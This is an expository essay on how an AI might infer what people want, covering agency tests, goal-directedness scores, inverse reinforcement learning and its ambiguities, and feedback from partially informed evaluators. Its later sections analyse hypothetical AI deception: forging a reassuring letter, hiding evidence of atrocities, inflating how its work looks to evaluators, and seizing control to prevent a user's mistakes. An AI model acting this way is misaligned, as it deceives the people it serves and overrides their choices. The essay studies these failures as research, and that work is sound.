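*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its way of choosing when its actions came to have different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does so as well as any plug, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. According to Kenton and colleagues, Orseau and colleagues might mistake such a rock for an agent because they consider only what a system actually does.

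In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Ice makes it slip in the opposite direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. An experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse starts going left, it was choosing its direction because of where that direction led.

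Further experiments separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The mouse cares which square it stands on only because that affects whether it gets the cheese. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side, it will change direction again. But if the experimenter also makes getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice.

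A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

Humans pass this test easily, because they usually change what they do when they learn that their actions would have different results, and an experimenter can tell them so. For example, he could tell the man playing the clicker game that it no longer keeps his score. If the man then goes to bed, the score probably attracted him. If he keeps clicking, he may just be putting off going to bed.

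Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every decision and every goal correctly, but the proof assumes that agents maximise expected utility in every situation the experimenter creates, which people don't do. If a smoker learns what cigarettes do to her lungs and keeps smoking, she may not care about her lungs, or she may care and fail to act on it. The procedure can't distinguish these cases without some way to separate her wants from her planner, the process that turns those wants into behaviour.

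The proof also assumes that decisions with no goal in common belong to different agents, since no experiment could show otherwise. Under this assumption, Karl counts as two agents if his choice of lunch and his vote have no goal in common.

### A score for goal-directedness

People pursue some things single-mindedly and others half-heartedly, so a yes or no is a crude answer to whether they want something. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea. They measure how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

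To make such a prediction, one has to say how an agent with that goal would behave, and real agents aren't perfect. For each level of success that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. They then choose the level that predicts the system best. For a utility function U and a system with behaviour π, the score is

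$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^*}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D\left(\log \pi^*(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

The sum runs over the system's decisions D. Pa_D is the information available at each decision, |D| is the number of options, and π* ranges over the model behaviours, one or more for each level of success. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, where entropy is a measure of randomness.

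Suppose a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also goes towards it 80% of the time, and its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess between two directions scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one decision with two options. A mouse that always avoided it would get the same score, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal.

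A person would get a positive goal-directedness score for most of the things she works towards with any success. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for anything its decisions cannot affect. A football fan watching at home can want her team to win more than she wants anything else that day, and she still scores zero for the result. Goal-directedness is evidence of a want, but people also want many things they cannot affect.

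The score can also make someone's wants look narrower than they are. MacDermott and colleagues tested their method on a small grid where an agent must reach a goal area without stepping off a cliff. Enlarging the area from one square to four made the task easier, so success became weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. When they let the computer search for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so seemed to want only those. Similarly, a man who wants coffee and walks to the nearest café will look as if he wants that café in particular.

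Unlike the experiments with the slippery ice, the score also doesn't separate ends from means. If the only way a woman's work affects what she can buy is through her bank balance, a theorem of MacDermott and colleagues implies that she scores at least as high for the balance as for the things she buys with it. An AI that used the score to decide what she wants might therefore add money to her account while leaving her nothing to buy with it.

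Any deterministic system gets the maximum score for a goal defined over its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend measuring goals over other variables, such as the state of the world afterwards. This rules out some trivial goals, but if the observer leaves out the variable a person cares about, the person's score may be misleadingly low. The observer also needs to know what would have happened if the system had behaved differently, which is easy to find out on a grid but much harder in a human life.

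### Whether the answer depends on the observer

In each of these methods the observer makes choices before looking at any behaviour, such as which goals to list, which variables to measure, or where the system ends. Abel and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. On the account they adopt, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to its inputs. They argue that a system has each of these properties only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior commitments about what counts as having them.

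A stick can be part of the person wielding it or part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing. Whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which causal variables the observer chooses, as Kenton and colleagues say. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of keeping it at 20, unless we have a principle for ruling out such goals as meaningless. Adaptation also depends on what we count as a change. A system that follows a fixed rule adapts in the sense that its output changes with its input, but not in the sense that the rule changes.

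Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they give neither a mathematical definition of a reference frame nor a proof. They argue convincingly that every verdict needs a frame, but they give less support for their further claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it from the train or from the platform, but if she is about to step off, we have a good reason to use the platform. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible way to choose between frames. Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on which reasonable frame we choose. A human is an agent in nearly all reasonable frames, so the remaining dispute is about what she wants.

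On that question the observer's purposes may matter more. Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, commented under jbkjr's summary that the same human can have several intentional-stance descriptions, depending on her environment and on what the observer hopes to gain from the model. (Steiner also denies that humans have a single set of true values.)

Others think that agency depends less on the observer. A participant in *Natural abstractions are observer dependent*, a written conversation, accepts that Dennett locates agency in a predictive strategy, but thinks the important question is why the strategy works so well. The participant thinks the answer lies almost entirely in the world, not in the observer's map of it. Science has done well by treating oranges and planets as real things, and the participant sees little reason to treat agents differently.

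John Wentworth similarly holds that predictive power is not the only criterion for deciding which systems want something. In a discussion of what the bacterium *E. coli* wants, a commenter suggested to him that it has no particular wants, and that we only ascribe wants to it as a convenient way of thinking. The commenter added that a model that predicts a human well will also predict the human together with her phone, so an engineer who looks for good predictive models will find too many. Wentworth replied that he expects structural criteria to eliminate most of the candidates.

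His example is the flow of a fluid. The Navier–Stokes equations leave out individual molecules and use only averages, such as the density and momentum in each small region. We can predict the averages in one region from those in the neighbouring regions and some general properties of the fluid. If we also tracked how widely the molecules' speeds vary, we would need more statistics to predict that. If we left out the density in some regions, we could no longer predict the averages in the others. So this description is closed, while slightly more or less detailed ones are not.

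Wentworth expects "human" to be a natural level of description in the same way, one that includes wants and has few similar alternatives. If he is right, the engineer doesn't need to choose between thousands of permissible interpretations. In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), he discussed a research plan for understanding agency through such natural abstractions, and the topics included bacteria and financial markets. *The Plan − 2023 Version* describes natural abstraction as the main focus of the past few years.

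For people, though, this is still an expectation. If the agent level were closed, a person's beliefs, wants and perceptions would be enough to predict her later beliefs and wants. They often are, but three glasses of wine change what someone wants without giving her any new information. Wentworth could treat alcohol as a general property of the system, like the viscosity of a fluid, but then the description would be closed only for a given level of drink. The phone is a harder case, because someone who keeps her plans and her friends' birthdays in it may be more predictable with the phone included, and it isn't obvious that the closed description covers only her body.

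### Optimisers in the brain

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor looks for wants in the brain's mechanism rather than in behaviour. She assumes that the brain contains one or more systems that approximately maximise expected utility, and she defines a person's values as what those systems want. She has said that "wants" may be a better word than "values".

One reason for the definition is that people misreport their preferences. A dinner guest may ask for a second helping of a dish he dislikes to win his host's good opinion, and Taylor would judge what he wants by what he is pursuing, not by what he asks for. She accepts that culture may affect what the optimisers want, but she thinks it has more effect on what people say about their values, because words are easier to fake.

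One reader proposed that an AI could collect many human judgments and learn to predict them. Taylor replied that this would capture what people say about their values rather than what they want as agents. It is easy to check whether a robot has washed the dishes without breaking them, but nobody has a set of correct answers about human values to train on, because values are states of mind rather than behaviour. She thought one would have to infer a person's goals by modelling how that person plans.

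Another reader objected that people say they value a peaceful and stable society, while any optimisers in their brains probably work to benefit those people, their families or their local groups. On Taylor's definition, people would want a peaceful society only to the extent that some optimiser pursues it. The definition might rightly exclude values that people only claim to hold, but it could also exclude a value that someone sincerely endorses and rarely gets to act on.

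To apply the definition, the engineer also needs a way to recognise an optimiser among neurons. He has to decide when a piece of tissue counts as wanting something, the same problem he had with the whole person. He might have more evidence to use inside the brain. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering the algorithms in an artificial neural network might show which variables it pursues, and that the findings might hold up in new situations. In 2024 they considered that research still in its infancy, and a brain is much harder to take apart and rerun. If the engineer did find the optimisers, there might be several. The man at his clicker game could have one that wants points and another that wants sleep, and Taylor's definition doesn't determine which of them an AI should serve.

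## Separating what a person wants from the mistakes they make

Even a person with a single optimiser in her brain would make mistakes, because no brain can work out the best action every time. Her behaviour depends on her wants and on the planner that turns them into actions, so an AI that sees only her actions has to infer both.

### Not knowing what one's own beliefs imply

Suppose the operator is playing chess and moves her queen to a square that lets her opponent mate in two. An observer who assumes that people always choose the best available action must conclude that she wanted to lose. Anyone else watching would think she wanted to win and missed something. The rules and the position imply that the move loses, and she knows both, but she hasn't worked out the implication. No human is logically omniscient, which would mean knowing everything that follows from one's beliefs. The mathematics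 of expected utility doesn't allow for her mistake, because the rules of probability require her to consider a claim at least as likely as any other claim that implies it.

The chess case is easy because we know what she is trying to do. Wentworth's case of a political position that changes in half an hour is harder, because we have no known goal like checkmate to judge the change by. In *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, he says that people revise their beliefs, their strategies and even what they believe their values are as they notice new implications. Suppose a voter supports a cap on rents because she wants poor families to find homes. A friend argues that landlords would let fewer flats, and she changes her mind. If the friend is right, her old position was a mistake like the queen move, and an AI that inferred from her votes that she wants rents capped has learned that mistake. If the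 friend is wrong, her new position is the mistake. The argument may also have changed what she cares about, in which case neither position need be a mistake.

A reader of Wentworth's post blamed this problem on being finite rather than on being embedded, and is right about the queen move. A chess program that exchanges moves through a fixed channel is in Alexei's position, yet it still misses mates when it has too little time to search. But being embedded causes mistakes too. Even a mind with unlimited computing power couldn't correctly predict a lamp wired to do the opposite of its prediction. More practically, people plan with physical brains, which work less well after wine or too little sleep, and an AI that can affect those brains can cause mistakes as well as misread them.

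### Planners and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and tries to infer the reward function, which represents what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether this can work when nobody knows how rational the person is.

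They make the observer's task as easy as possible. He already knows the person's policy π, the complete list of what she would do in every situation, so watching her can teach him nothing more. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner–reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if

$$p(R)=\pi$$

and the observer has to pick the right pair from all the compatible ones. Unfortunately, every reward function belongs to a compatible pair. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that returns π whatever the reward function is.

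A dieter buys no biscuits at the shop but eats one when a colleague offers it. We would ordinarily say that she wants to lose weight and gave in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other kinds of pair, and the table applies them to her.

| Pair | Reward at the shop | Reward at the office | How the planner chooses | What serving this reward would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Leave biscuits 1, buy them 0 | Refuse 0, eat 1 | Takes the highest reward | She should go on exactly as she does |
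| Perfectly anti-rational | Leave biscuits −1, buy them 0 | Refuse 0, eat −1 | Takes the lowest reward | She should buy biscuits and refuse the colleague's |
| Indifferent to reward | 0 for everything | 0 for everything | Follows her policy regardless | Nothing anyone does matters to her |

With all three planners, she leaves the biscuits on the shelf and eats the one at the office. We can extend each pair to any other situation in the same way. For example, if she tells a friend that she regrets eating the biscuit, she gets a reward of 1 for saying so under the perfectly rational pair.

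Her behaviour also fits the reverse of the ordinary explanation. In this version, she wants to gain weight, and her planner does what the real one would do for someone who wanted the opposite. The two reversals cancel, so she still eats the biscuit.

An AI that picks the wrong pair can do a lot of harm. A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and others, which implies that whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the maximum under some reward function. The observer can't rule out that reward function, because some planner makes it fit everything the person does.

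Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling all of someone's rewards doesn't change what she should do, and neither does adding a potential, which works roughly like a deposit that she receives on entering a room and returns on leaving. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines the reward function only up to such a potential, even when the observer knows the planner, the environment and how much the person discounts the future. Watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments can remove much of this ambiguity. But watching the dieter in new kitchens wouldn't separate the pairs in the table, because they all predict the same behaviour in every kitchen.

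Economists have a related problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they can't infer all of a person's rewards, her beliefs and how much she discounts the future from her choices alone. The dieter who eats a biscuit may love biscuits, care little about next summer, or think that one biscuit makes no difference.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

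When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by running p on R, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. The three pairs in the table are hardly more complex than π. To build the indifferent one, we take the program for π, wrap it in a planner that ignores its input, and set every reward to zero. For some small constant c, then,

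$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c$$

for every compatible pair (p, R), where p_π is the planner that always returns π.

Suppose the wrapping adds 100 bits to the shortest program for the dieter's policy. An explanation we would accept must specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. If that adds 5,000 bits to the policy program, and the observer halves a pair's probability for every extra bit, he will favour the indifferent pair by 2⁴⁹⁰⁰ to 1.

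Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the acceptable explanation needs so many extra bits. They support the conjecture with examples of how detailed human error is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of someone's planner would need details like this for every bias she has. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't separate the acceptable explanation from its mirror image, because two minus signs turn either into the other.

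The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair is the shortest program, but they would have to know the right pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that simplicity still doesn't identify the right pair when it counts the programs' running time as well as their length.

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from what we want an AI to do. He imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of everything a human would do after any sequence of observations. Its task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open. (The table would also lack the many things that people care about but can't show through their actions, which Paul de Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes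 to infer from their other values.)

The lookup table isn't enough because a perfect model of the chess player predicts the queen move, and an AI that copies that move will lose the same game. To play better on her behalf, the AI has to know which parts of her behaviour to keep. The usual standard in machine learning, that a more accurate model is a better one, doesn't help it decide this. Christiano therefore calls the model of her errors "the main affair". He accepts that a crude model of errors is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but doubts that it would be enough for designing a city. He also thinks that fully describing human imperfections would be no easier than fully describing human behaviour.

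### Assuming a model of human error

In practice, researchers assume a form for the planner. The most common choice is Boltzmann rationality, on which better options are more likely but never certain. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the probability of a choice c as

$$P(c)\propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

where β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to taking the best option every time.

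Suppose refusing the biscuit is worth 2 to the dieter and eating it is worth 1. If β is 1, she refuses with probability e²/(e² + e) ≈ 0.73. If β is 5, she refuses more than 99% of the time.

The observer infers her wants by running the formula backwards. If she eats the biscuit on eight days out of ten, the odds are 4 to 1, so with β = 1 eating must be worth ln 4 ≈ 1.39 more to her than refusing. A different positive β would change the size of this gap but not its direction. The formula therefore always implies that what someone does most often in a situation is what she most wants to do there. It can treat an occasional slip as a mistake, but not a habit she regrets. Requiring β to be positive excludes the anti-rational pair, but the pair the observer infers is still uncomfortably close to the perfectly rational one.

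*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the formula from the economist Daniel McFadden's 1974 work on choice to the methods that now train chatbots on people's comparisons between answers. It concludes that such training can produce useful behaviour, but that the comparisons only partly determine the reward.

Boltzmann rationality is also an odd description of someone who can't think things through. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that an agent can follow the formula perfectly only if it estimates the value of its actions perfectly. The chess player would have to know exactly how bad the queen move was to play it with the right low probability. The paper also considers a weaker assumption, that the person is still learning and her average regret shrinks towards zero. The observer can then infer her preferred action in each situation,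 but generally not how she ranks the other actions.

The formula can also treat inconsistent choices as mistakes when they aren't. A person may have no preference between two careers because the careers are good in such different ways, and may choose law on one day and music on another if forced to choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that such forced choices make a fully rational person look like one who makes random mistakes.

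*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds two systematic kinds of error, false beliefs and inconsistency over time, to the formula. It models the inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is a constant. An agent that discounts like this may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

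In their main example, Alice is looking for lunch. Suppose a doughnut gives her 6 units of pleasure at once but takes away 4 a step later, while a vegetarian café gives her 2 at once and 4 more a step later. The café is better overall, with a total of 6 to the doughnut's 2. The doughnut shop is three steps away, the café is five, and k is 1. The table shows how much she values each option when she sets out and when she reaches the door of the doughnut shop.

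| Where Alice is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| Setting out | 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.70 | 2/6 + 4/7 ≈ 0.90 |
| At the doughnut shop's door | 6/1 − 4/2 = 4.00 | 2/3 + 4/4 ≈ 1.67 |

She sets out for the café and ends up eating a doughnut. Evans and colleagues call an agent like Alice Naive, because she expects her later self to value things as she does now. A Sophisticated agent, Beth, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer who allows for both types can infer from either walk that the person prefers the café. (Whether Alice at the door is making a mistake, or a different part of her is getting what it wants, is a further question.)

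However, the observer can't always be sure. If a noodle bar on Beth's route is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. The model of Evans and colleagues assigns a probability to each possible explanation.

In one test, a person took three walks, choosing the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, while a version that left out inconsistency over time inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% thought the person preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so this may not be a majority. The comparison also takes human opinion as the standard. It shows that the model makes roughly the assumptions we make about each other, but not that those assumptions are correct. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard among their priorities.

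Later researchers have modelled other limitations. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory, and infers the details of a person's memory from what she does. It assumes that both the person and the observer know how the task works, and describes its memory model as probably too simple to describe real people.

An observer who ignores such limitations cannot always account for their effects with an unusual reward function. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated 100 drives by a driver with limited attention, then searched for the mixture of rewards, randomness and discounting that best explained them. Even the best mixture failed to capture how the driver behaved, though the researchers had picked the scenario to make this point.

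### When the assumed model is wrong

No model of human error will be exactly right, so the engineer needs to know how much the inaccuracy matters. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study an observer who has unlimited data and assumes one of the standard models. They ask how a person's real planner can differ from that model before the observer infers the wrong reward function.

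How much error a model of human behaviour can tolerate depends on what the AI needs. If the AI only has to find the best behaviour in the same environment, the Boltzmann model works for anyone whose most likely action in every situation is the best one. This covers many kinds of clumsiness, but not a dieter who usually takes the biscuit against her own interests. If the AI has to rank all possible ways of behaving, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about the value of β. A model that assumes people are perfectly rational can't be wrong about anything in either case.

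None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate found the sensitivity to the discount rate surprising, since researchers often choose that rate fairly arbitrarily. Their results require an exact match, and they presumed that small errors would leave the inferred reward roughly right. But in their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they concluded that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the reward function.

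Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also prove a pessimistic result. When actions can vary continuously, as in steering, then for any data and any assumed model there is a possible human who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose reward function is very far from the inferred one. They construct this human by making her depart from the model only at the exact actions the observer happened to see. They argue that real people are unlikely to deviate from a model in this way.

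They therefore add an assumption, called log-concavity. Informally, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. Let θ* be the numbers that describe her true reward function and θ̃ the ones the observer infers. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where D measures how far her behaviour is from the model, averaged over the situations she gets into, and c is a constant that depends on how strongly the assumption holds. Halving D halves the bound on the squared error, so improving the model is worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect. But the assumption can fail in quite simple navigation problems, and an observer who relies on the bound there may be badly wrong without knowing it.

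Hong and colleagues tested this on small grids and a spacecraft-landing game. The ten people who played the game tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the way these people actually played, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. This is encouraging, but the observer had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also assumed that, given the right model, the data would determine the right reward function. They considered ambiguity a separate issue, so their result doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann.

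A rough model may still be much better than none. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), an observer who wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality made very poor inferences, while one who knew the kind of irrationality but not its strength often did much better. For the dieter, it may be enough to know that she gives too much weight to immediate pleasure. Someone still has to provide that knowledge. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a method must either assume how behaviour relates to reward or learn it from data. Learning it would require cases where we already know what people want, but as Jessica Taylor pointed out, nobody has a set of correct answers about human values.

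Decisions made under uncertainty can reveal more about what a person wants. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance that they are ill exceeds 20%. At exactly 20% she is indifferent, so she must consider missing an illness four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that observers can recover trade-offs of this kind exactly, even from some decision-makers who don't choose optimally, and that greater uncertainty makes this easier. This doesn't contradict the theorem about planners and rewards, because the method assumes that the doctor is trying to avoid bad mistakes rather than make them.

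### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. We judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and our judgments often agree. Since their theorem applies to human observers too, we must share some assumptions that we didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and Armstrong later developed a research agenda that relies on them. An engineer could write some of them into an AI. One is that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which would exclude the anti-rational dieter. Another is that calm regret is evidence of a mistake, which would count against the perfectly rational dieter.

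But people share these assumptions only partly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If an engineer asks the operator which of her choices were mistakes, her answer will depend partly on how he asks.

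Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more general assumption, called resource rationality, that many apparent errors come from using limited time and memory sensibly. For example, acting out of habit can look like a mistake, but it saves the effort of planning. An observer who assumes this gives more weight to decisions made after longer thought. If the chess player blunders with ten seconds on the clock but not with ten minutes, the observer infers that she wanted to win. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the trouble with simplicity.

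Resource rationality does so by adding the normative assumption that thinking helps people get what they want. This excludes a player who wants to lose and whose planner gets worse at losing the longer she thinks, even though she fits the same record. The assumption seems safe for chess but is less safe for the voter, who may spend half an hour thinking only about the arguments that a persuasive AI has selected for her. Armstrong and Mindermann worry instead that explaining biases as optimal may require imagining the environment in which humans evolved, which risks confusing what people want with what evolution selected for.

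Any assumption about errors also affects what counts as manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI overrides someone's wants when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves them badly. Under the perfectly rational pair, this can never happen, because a drugged operator who types 10 is getting what she wants while drugged. With a better pair, the AI can recognise the harm, but it also has a reason to take over whenever someone is about to make a mistake. It could seize the chess player's hand and move the queen somewhere safer. To object, we would have to say that the chess player wanted to win by her own play, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their definitions don't yet capture self-determination.

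### Looking at the algorithm

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, so the engineer might learn more by examining how the brain reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently, and she calls his bet.

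She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe he has the tens because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both explain the call.

Armstrong and Mindermann then write a short program for each version of Alice. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who reads the programs can see which Alice wants the money, although both do the same thing in this hand. We could probably tell with a human Alice too, by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people pursue money and love.

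The engineer still needs a normative assumption to infer what Alice wants from the program, for instance that she wants the outcome whose probability she checks before acting. That assumption is much easier to accept than a complete list of human biases. It could also help with the dieter. If her brain predicts her weight when she plans her shopping but doesn't when a biscuit is in front of her, we have some reason to call eating the biscuit a mistake.

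But the programs are easy to read only because their variables have names like "cards" and "chance of winning", and we trust those names. Nobody has labelled the neurons in Alice's brain. Before the engineer can say that she is estimating Bob's hand, he has to find out which activity in her brain represents Bob's two cards, and what makes it represent them.

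## Wants about hidden facts and about options not taken

Both versions of Alice at the poker table care about two cards they can't see. Most wants are about something hidden in this way. A mother wants her son to be happy at his new school, but she can observe only his face and what he tells her.

*The Pointers Problem*, which John Wentworth published in 2020, argues that such wants would be hard to serve even if people never made mistakes. It imagines an ideal agent who has a clean boundary with the world and always maximises expected utility. Her world-model is a network of variables X, with arrows from causes to effects, and she picks the action A that maximises

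$$\mathbb{E}[u(X)\mid do(A)]$$

The "do" means that she brings A about herself rather than just learning that it happened. Seeing other people put up umbrellas is evidence of rain, but putting up your own isn't. Nearly all the variables in X are latent, meaning she infers them and never observes them directly. She infers trees, cars and other people's moods from the light that reaches her eyes. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a film of it.

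### Caring about people one never thinks of

An embedded agent has to fit a model of the whole world into a small part of it. Wentworth borrows a solution from programming called lazy evaluation. A programmer can write a one-line rule that generates every even number, and the computer works out each one only when the program needs it. A person's knowledge of Mumbai may work similarly. She has never thought about its bakers, but if someone asks, she can infer that there are some and that they can be happy or miserable.

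Her utility function can be lazy too. Suppose it has one term for each person in the world:

$$u(X)=\sum_i f(X_i)$$

If a decision affects only her neighbour, she can compare the neighbour's term under each option and ignore the other terms. Helping him might raise his term from 4 to 6, a gain of 2 whatever the baker's term is. She can therefore act on a utility function that includes the baker without ever thinking of the baker.

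This is also why choices don't reveal wants like the football fan's. The baker's term is the same under all the woman's options, so it cancels out, and she makes the same choices whether she wishes him well, wishes him ill or doesn't care. The observer can't tell which from her choices, even though he knows that her planner is perfect. He could ask her, or look at how she treats the strangers she does affect. He needs some such evidence if he is building a capable AI, because the AI may be able to affect the baker even though she can't.

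The cancellation depends on the utility function being a sum. If she cared about equality between the two men, how much she did for her neighbour would depend on how well off she thought the baker was.

She may also never find out whether she got what she wanted. Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave our names on a plaque on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If someone removes the plaque just before launch, we don't get what we wanted, but we may never know.

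### A search or a forged letter

Suppose a woman's friend went missing ten years ago, and she wants the friend to be well. Her utility is 10 if the friend is well and 0 otherwise, and she correctly puts the chance that the friend is well at 40%. Her AI can either search for the friend or forge a reassuring letter.

The search always reveals what happened. If the friend is in trouble, it also leads to a rescue half the time, which raises the chance that the friend is well to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The letter does nothing for the friend. But the woman would take a genuine letter as proof that her friend is well, and she thinks this one has a 10% chance of being forged. After reading it, she estimates her utility at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4.

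| Action | Chance that the friend is well | Expected utility | The woman's average estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| Search | 0.7 | 7 | 7 |
| Forge a letter | 0.4 | 4 | 9.4 |

An AI that maximises her utility will search, while one that maximises her estimate of it will forge the letter. She would have to be much more suspicious to be protected. If she thinks the letter is forged with probability q, her estimate is 10 − 6q, which is more than 7 whenever q is below a half.

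An honest search can't raise her estimate this much on average. If her beliefs are accurate, the good and bad news from a search average out to the true expected utility. To raise her average estimate further, the AI has to either help the friend more or mislead the woman.

An AI can make the same mistake without forging anything. In *The Pointers Problem*, an AI shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of them, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. People rank any world low if its pictures include mass graves, but such pictures mostly come from news reports. The AI may conclude that people want to keep mass graves out of the news, and choose a world where the killing goes unreported.

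The AI could instead ask people to rank its actions. The woman would then reject the forgery, because she can see that it gives her an expected utility of only 4. But this works only because she understands what forging a letter would do. For a more complicated action, she may not be able to work out all the effects, or her model of the world may predict them wrongly. The action may not even fit into her model, as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

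### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

The standard theory of training chatbots on people's comparisons, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, assumes that those people see everything the AI did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop this assumption. Their evaluator sees only an observation o(s) of the full course of events s, and forms a belief B about what happened. If G(s) is how good the events really are by her standards, the usual training method learns to maximise

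$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid o(s))\,G(s')$$

This is her estimate of how good the events were, the quantity in the last column of the table.

Suppose that the behaviour that looks best to the woman isn't the best, and that the best behaviour doesn't look best to her. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always produce the same observation, the AI that looks best must show at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, where the AI looks better because it makes her overestimate what it has done, as it does by forging the letter. Her average overestimate is 0 after a search and 0.6 × 9.4 = 5.64 after the forgery.

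The other fault is overjustification, where the AI gives up real value to keep her from underestimating its work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

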